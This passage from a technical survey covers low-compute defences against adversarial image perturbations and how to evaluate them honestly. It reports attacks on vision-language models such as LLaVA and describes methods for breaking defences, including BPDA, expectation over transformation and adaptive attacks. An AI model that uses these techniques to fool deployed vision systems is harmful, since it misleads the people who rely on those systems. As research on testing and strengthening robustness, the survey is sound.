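TeCoA is the better choice for someone who only needs ImageNet's classes, because it trains on their labels, but its 44.3% is well below the 56.1% that Swin-B reached after a week of PGD training. FARE keeps more of CLIP's accuracy on other datasets, but not on all of them. On satellite photographs, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

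FARE's main advantage is that its encoder can replace the original in other systems without retraining them. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with changes of up to 4/255, trying to make it produce six chosen outputs. They used 25 images for each output and 10,000 steps per attack. All 150 attacks succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with the FARE encoder trained at that radius. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reintroduces text into fine-tuning to improve zero-shot robustness further.

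Like the one-epoch fine-tuning for several norms described earlier, these methods are cheap because someone else has already paid for the long training run.

### Generated training images

Pretrained image generators can also supply training data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with ten-step TRADES, using 50 million images that another team had already generated with a diffusion model. Transformers easily overfit small datasets, and their smaller network reached only 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained on real images alone. Accuracy was 73.8% when 90% of the training images were generated and 73.6% when all of them were.

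Their larger network reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 1.3 points above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with their very large WideResNet.

Generated images don't reduce the computation each training step needs, though. The smaller transformer reached 71.3% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, and the larger one scored 3.7 points higher after 10,000. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the reported speeds imply that the first run took about 2.6 hours and the second about 43 hours, roughly 16 times as long, on the same cluster of Google's TPU chips.

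Wu and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the 71.54% result described earlier relied partly on synthetic images.

### Voting over noisy copies

The remaining methods use extra computation for each prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies mentioned earlier, to give any classifier certified robustness. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy.

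Suppose the classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class with probability at least p. Then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter which class is most probable. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. This version of the formula treats all the other classes as a single rival with probability 1 − p. The full version uses the runner-up's own probability and can give a larger radius.

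To prove this, Cohen and colleagues show that the worst classifier consistent with p is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. For this classifier, a change of size d lowers the probability of the winning class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 lowers it to Φ(0.33) = 0.63, still a majority, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 0.5. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it holds for networks of any size.

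Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method uses a lower confidence bound calculated from the votes. Even if all n copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). The table shows the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify with σ = 0.5.

| Copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
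| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

To certify the radius of 1.16 in the example, at least 688 copies must all agree.

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images, which doesn't require generating adversarial examples. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on a consumer GPU. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and gave 65% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25. With so few copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote among copies was too close. An attacker can cause abstentions by pushing an image towards a tie, even within the certified radius.

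### A ready-made denoiser

Most classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so smoothing normally involves training one specially. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this by putting a public diffusion model in front of a public classifier, with no further training of either. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of many strengths, so the method looks up the setting that matches σ, runs the denoiser once on each noisy copy and classifies the result.

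The table compares the two methods on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing with a specially trained ResNet-50 (2019) | Smoothing with a ready-made denoiser (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

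Part of the gain comes from a better classifier, a large transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. The advantage almost disappears at a radius of 3, where the method needs so much noise that the denoiser starts to add content that wasn't in the original image. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser only once. Running it step by step, as an image generator does, gives a sharper picture, but the added details may belong to another class.

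The certificates cover only ℓ2 perturbations, and the radii are small for images of this size. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 on a 224×224 image can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. A certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 is therefore a very different result from AdvXL's 71.0% under AutoAttack.

Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per ImageNet image. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32 on an A100 GPU. One certificate takes about four hours if that is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

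### Cleaning the image first

Diffusion purification removes the attack from each image before classifying it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then runs a diffusion model step by step to recover a clean picture, which an ordinary classifier labels. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the image, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains.

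Purification is attractive because it doesn't depend on the type of attack. On CIFAR-10, the same defence had a reported accuracy of 70.0% under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 and 55.0% under StAdv, which warps the image. Nie and colleagues also tested 512 ImageNet images at 4/255 and reported accuracies of 40.9% for a ResNet-50, 43.2% for DeiT-S and 44.4% for a WideResNet. These scores were 3 to 8 points above those of adversarially trained networks with the same designs.

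The defence looked stronger than it was because the gradients needed to attack it are hard to compute. An attacker has to follow the gradient back through every denoising step, and it can vanish or explode along the way. The calculation also takes a lot of memory, and fresh noise changes the result each time. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for these problems, which succeeded against purification defences that had withstood earlier attacks. The scores of Nie and colleagues are therefore best treated as upper limits.

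Adversarial training has overtaken even the original scores, with more than 71% on ImageNet at the same radius. Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and can't defend against colour-related corruptions, so it probably wouldn't stop recolouring attacks.

### Reasoning about the image

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can use extra computation to reason in words before answering. One experiment tested OpenAI's o1-v on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 ImageNet-like pictures altered to fool other models. More reasoning cut the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%.

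McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, suggest that reasoning helps only when attacked images resemble the training data closely enough for the model to follow instructions about them. They compared three versions of LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training, and two much larger models with none. Each model classified the Attack-Bard images first directly, in at most 5 tokens (word fragments), and then after describing the image in up to 500 tokens.

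| Model | Adversarial training | Clean images, direct → reasoned | Attacked images, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | Two epochs, image encoder only | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | In pretraining and instruction tuning | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
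| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the larger models from 1,000, so only the gains are comparable between the two groups. On attacked images, reasoning gave a statistically significant gain only for the two adversarially trained models. But with 200 images, the difference between LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points and FARE's 9.5 is only six images. Adversarial training made a much bigger difference than reasoning, since the FARE version without reasoning beat ordinary LLaVA with reasoning by 11.5 points.

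An experiment with full access to the models gives clearer evidence. McDonald and colleagues attacked 12 image-question pairs with a correct description of the object added to the prompt, and told the model to trust the description if the two conflicted. At a very large radius of 64/255, repeating the description five times raised the average number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA. At 16/255, it also helped the FARE version, raising the average from 19 to 27. These results only measure how long an attack takes, and an attacker who runs more steps could still succeed. The defender also needs to know the right answer in advance, so this is more a test of the hypothesis than a usable defence.

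McDonald and colleagues then applied FARE to the image encoder of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. The fine-tuning took at most 9,000 batches of 24 images on four H100 GPUs. After this, thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved the model's accuracy on Attack-Bard, while the original model gained little. Fine-tuning at a radius of 4/255 gave higher accuracy before reasoning than fine-tuning at larger radii, but reasoning added less, which complicates the idea that robust models gain most.

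### How many predictions pay for a training run?

A defence that uses m forward passes for each prediction adds m − 1 passes to the usual one. If an adversarial training run takes C passes, the two costs are equal after

N = C / (m − 1)

predictions. The week-long Swin-B run took 8 passes for each of 1.28 million images in each of 100 epochs, so C is about 1.02 billion. Smoothing with 100 copies adds 99 passes per prediction, which gives N = 10.4 million.

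The table also includes a two-epoch FARE-style run, for which C is about 59 million. The table assumes that the classifier is the same size in every case, that a denoising step takes as much computation as a classifier pass, and that purification takes 150 denoising steps, or 15% of a 1,000-step diffusion process.

| Defence at prediction time | Predictions to equal the week-long run | Predictions to equal two epochs of FARE |
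|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 100 copies | 10.4 million | 600,000 |
| Purification, 150 steps | 6.8 million | 390,000 |
| Smoothing, 10,000 copies | 102,000 | 5,900 |
| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | 10,200 | 590 |

Measured times lead to similar estimates. A week on eight V100s is 4.8 million GPU-seconds. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported, that is enough for about 32 million predictions with 100 copies each, or 44,000 certificates with 100,000 copies each. These numbers are higher than those in the table mainly because a ResNet-50 takes less computation than a Swin-B. Using a ready-made denoiser would lower them, since the one Carlini and colleagues used has 552 million parameters and is larger than their classifier.

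The right choice depends heavily on how often the classifier runs. A hospital that classifies 1,000 scans a day would take 28 years to reach the break-even point of 10.4 million predictions, while a car camera that records 30 frames a second would reach it in four days. If the defender has to repeat the adversarial training for tuning or for new attacks, each extra run raises the break-even point by another 10.4 million predictions.

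The calculation compares only computation, but the defences also differ in protection and delay. Smoothing gives provable robustness to small ℓ2 changes, whereas the week of PGD training gives robustness to larger ℓ∞ changes that has been tested but not proved. Many processors can classify smoothing's noisy copies in parallel, but purification has to run its denoising steps one after another, so extra hardware does little to speed up a single purified prediction.

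## How can one tell whether a cheap defence is really robust?

The best evidence that a defence is robust is that people have tried hard to break it and failed. Even then, its accuracy under their attacks is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be flawed. They also estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

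Low-compute defences need the most suspicion. PGD training exposes the network to a fairly strong attack on every batch. Many low-compute methods leave that attack out, so training doesn't show whether it would succeed. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method SSAT had 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, five points higher than a network trained with PGD and no weight averaging. Under AutoAttack, SSAT had 38.3% accuracy, six points lower than the PGD-trained network.

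### How gradients mislead an attack

Gradient masking can arise by accident in training, as with the thresholds that MNIST networks learned. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes it, and found three mechanisms:

- **Shattered gradients.** Some step in the defence, such as rounding, has no useful derivative. The output stays constant and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
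- **Random gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random for each prediction, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs many steps in a row, as image purification does.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

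Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. But an attacker who adds 8/255 raises the value to 0.71, which turns the seventh digit into a one.

Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the jump with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reportedly had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA cut it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, because the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned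 to resist a stronger one.

For random defences, the attack can average the gradient over several random draws:

(1/k) · (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇Lₖ)

Expectation over transformation (EOT) tests a randomised defence by optimising the attack over many of the defence's random choices. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

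### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one | The multi-step attack is stronger in principle, so it is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack does better than one with full access | An attacker with full access can also run every black-box attack |
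| Accuracy stays above zero when changes are unlimited | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Following the gradient should be far more efficient than guessing |
| A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful | The larger ball contains every change in the smaller one |

The second sign appeared in the original tests of thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%. The fifth sign appeared in the network described earlier that collapsed during single-step training, where a longer FGSM step did less damage than a shorter one.

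Some reported accuracies are too high to be possible under an attack that works. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, and Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can then do better than guessing.

These checks take little computation, but researchers still miss them. In 2024, IEEE S&P, one of the top computer-security conferences, accepted a defence whose own figures showed that the evaluation was wrong. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found a bug in the evaluation code, and changing one line cut the model's accuracy to 0%.

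The five signs can expose a bad evaluation, but a defence can show none of them and still rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that had passed all five checks. It adds random noise to the network's weights. On adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with 100 ImageNet classes and a radius of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network easier to fool.

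### A test sequence for a small budget

Testing a defence also takes computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that AutoAttack uses fewer than 200 passes per image on the weakest models and about 5,000 on a model with 50% robust accuracy. More robust models need more passes because AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds.

Running the test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 5 million passes, counting each image separately. Single-step training for 100 epochs takes 20 million, so the test adds a quarter to the computation. On ImageNet, the same training takes about 512 million passes and the test adds only 1%, so there is little reason to test less thoroughly at that scale.

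Each test can only lower the measured robustness, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest and stop once a defence falls below the alternative:

1. **Run 50-step PGD on 1,000 images.** This takes about 100,000 passes and finds most collapsed networks. A good score means little, as SSAT shows.
2. **Run AutoAttack on the same images.** Use a fixed sample for every method.
3. **Design an attack for this defence.** Give it access to the whole system, and replace any step that blocks gradients.
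4. **Try attack types that were not used in training.** Carlini and colleagues suggest rotations and shifts, because an attacker can try many of them without using gradients.
5. **Repeat the training with different random seeds.** Three runs without a collapse are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collapse rate of up to 63%.

The third step takes the most thought. Carlini and colleagues advise asking why existing attacks might fail on the defence and then adapting the attack accordingly. If the defence uses randomness, they suggest fixing the randomness first. An attack that fails even then is probably faulty. They also recommend doubling the number of iterations to check that the attack has converged, and testing any new attack on a defence known to be broken.

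The fourth step, unlike the others, tests a defence against changes it may not be claimed to resist. If a defence is claimed only to resist ℓ2 changes, a successful warping attack doesn't disprove that claim, but it does show that the defence may be of limited use against a real attacker, who has no reason to stay within the ℓ2 ball.

### What can 1,000 images show?

If a model's true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

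√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 3.1 points either way. A measured accuracy of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 53%.

Comparing two methods on different images is even less precise, because each score has its own error. Using the same images makes the comparison more precise, since only the images on which the methods disagree affect the difference between their scores. The last row of the table assumes that they disagree on 10% of images.

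| 95% margin at about 50% accuracy | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| One method's accuracy | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 points |
| Difference between methods, separate images | ±4.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Difference between methods, same images | ±2.0 points | ±0.6 points |

A test on 1,000 images is too small to reliably rank two methods that are one point apart. If one method alone is right on 55 images and the other alone is right on 45, the first leads by one point, but a split this uneven would often occur by chance even if the methods were equally accurate. If exactly one method is right on the same 10% share of images in a larger test, both methods must be tested on about 3,800 images to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to one point.

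Some published comparisons are less certain than they look because they use few test images. DiffPure, for example, was tested on 512 ImageNet images, which gives each score a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is larger than its smallest reported lead over adversarial training, which was 3 points.

These margins account only for the choice of test images. Results also vary between training runs of the same method. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 0.4 points for the more stable methods and far larger for methods that sometimes collapse. Testing one trained network on more images does not reduce this variation.

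### Searching for the smallest successful change

AutoAttack tests one radius at a time. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change to each image that makes the network misclassify it, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every radius. For example, if the smallest changes for five images are 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12 (in units of 1/255), robust accuracy is 60% at a radius of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255.

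Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks and kept the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. They built the combination by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, improved it most per pass. They used 17 robust networks to choose the combination and then tested it on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table compares the combination with AutoAttack at the radii where AutoAttack was run.

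| Norm | Networks on which 12,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

For ℓ2, the combined attacks are clearly stronger than AutoAttack because they reduce accuracy further. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combined attacks. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack is slightly better at the standard radius and usually takes fewer passes.

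The combination also comes in a smaller version, with 4,000 passes per image, which can reject weak defences early. More passes can only find smaller successful changes, so they can only lower a defence's score. If a new defence scores lower after 4,000 passes than an established one did after the full 12,000, testing can stop. Scionis and colleagues rejected a CIFAR-10 network from Maini and colleagues this way because another network was more robust at every ℓ∞ radius. The rejection applies only to ℓ∞. Maini's network had been trained on three norms and ranked third of 20 under ℓ1, while the other network ranked fourteenth.

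Rankings also changed with the radius. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across the radii tested. Some of these shifts may be chance, since small differences on 1,000 images can easily change the order, but they are a good reason to report results at several radii.

Every attack in the combination uses gradients, which is its main drawback for testing cheap defences. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the combination can't properly evaluate defences that mask gradients. It could replace the PGD test at the start of the sequence, but not the gradient-free part of AutoAttack or the attack designed for the defence.

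### The multi-resolution ensemble

A defence from 2024 shows how much an evaluation can change and that attacks can have errors too. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, without adversarial training. They started from an ordinary ResNet-152 with ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it for 13 epochs. Adding light adversarial training raised the scores to 78% and 51%, both above the previous records.

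The defence has three parts:

1. It shrinks the image to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise and shifts, and gives the network all four versions at once.
2. Simple classifiers read the network's intermediate layers. An attack that fools the last layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected.
3. A voting rule called CrossMax combines the answers so that one very confident layer can't decide the result.

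Suppose two layers give the classes dog and car the logits (2, 0), and an attack makes a third give (0, 9). Averaging them gives (1.33, 3), so the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which gives (0, −2) twice and (−9, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which is zero for both here. The median is (0, −2), so dog wins. (When combining layers, the actual defence uses the third-highest value instead of the median.)

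The same rule makes the defence hard to attack with gradients. The median for a class depends mainly on one layer at a time, so the gradient gives an attacker little information about how to fool the others. The noise and shifts also add randomness.

The CIFAR-10 result came from only 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. For CIFAR-100, the paper reports 48% accuracy, but its results also list 37.3% after both of the AutoAttack attacks used for random models, which is below the previous record of 42.7%. The 48% figure seems to come from running the attacked images through the network again, when new random noise made some of the attacks fail.

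Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, concluded that the randomness and the voting rule cause severe gradient masking. They tailored an attack to the defence and tested it on the model Fort released, which is weaker than the one behind the 72% figure.

| Test of the released model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Designed attack, first version | 4% | 1% |
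| Designed attack, corrected version | 11% | 14% |

The first version had a serious bug, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's image and allowed another change of 8/255, so the total could reach 160/255. Fort measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake. Comparing every attacked image with the original would have caught it.

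Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers, while staying within the limit. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%, a result Fort calls preliminary. Zhang and colleagues' corrected result comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about 7 points, and the two results may not be far apart. Both are well below the original 48% and the 42.7% that adversarial training had already reached. The defence probably retains some robustness, which is notable without adversarial training, but not enough to compete with adversarially trained models.

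Fort's other objection is that some successful attacks also change what people see. An attacked picture of a house looked like a road to the audience at a lecture, and one of the sea looked like a mountain. If this is common, counting such images as failures makes a defence look too weak, a problem that Bartoldson and colleagues also found. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes, so we can't tell from this how often it happens.

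The case also counts against a hypothesis behind the defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected a model to be robust if attacks on it produce changes that people can interpret. Attacks on this model often looked like the target class, but much of its measured robustness still disappeared.

### Do synthetic training images inflate the scores?

Even a perfect attack can overestimate robustness if synthetic training images closely resemble the test images. *Rethinking RobustBench* raises this concern. The record CIFAR-10 run of Bartoldson and colleagues used about 44,000 synthetic samples for every test image. Pan and Yao banned synthetic images from their benchmark to avoid this bias. They cite *Rethinking RobustBench* as showing that the bias can occur, but they don't say how large it is.

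Similarity between generated and test images doesn't by itself prove that the robustness scores are wrong. A generator trained only on the training images may produce pictures that are as close to any new photograph of the same kind as they are to the test images, and the gain in robustness would then be real. The gain would be misleading if the test set contained near-duplicates of training images, or shared other quirks with them that new photographs lack.

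Researchers could check whether synthetic training data inflates robustness scores by testing networks trained with and without it on both the old test set and new photographs. If the networks trained with synthetic data lost more accuracy on the new photographs, their old scores were probably inflated.

Until someone measures this, a fair comparison of training methods has to use the same data for each. Any bias would also favour the most expensive runs, because they use the most synthetic images. Cheaper methods trained only on real images may therefore be somewhat closer to the records than the leaderboard suggests.
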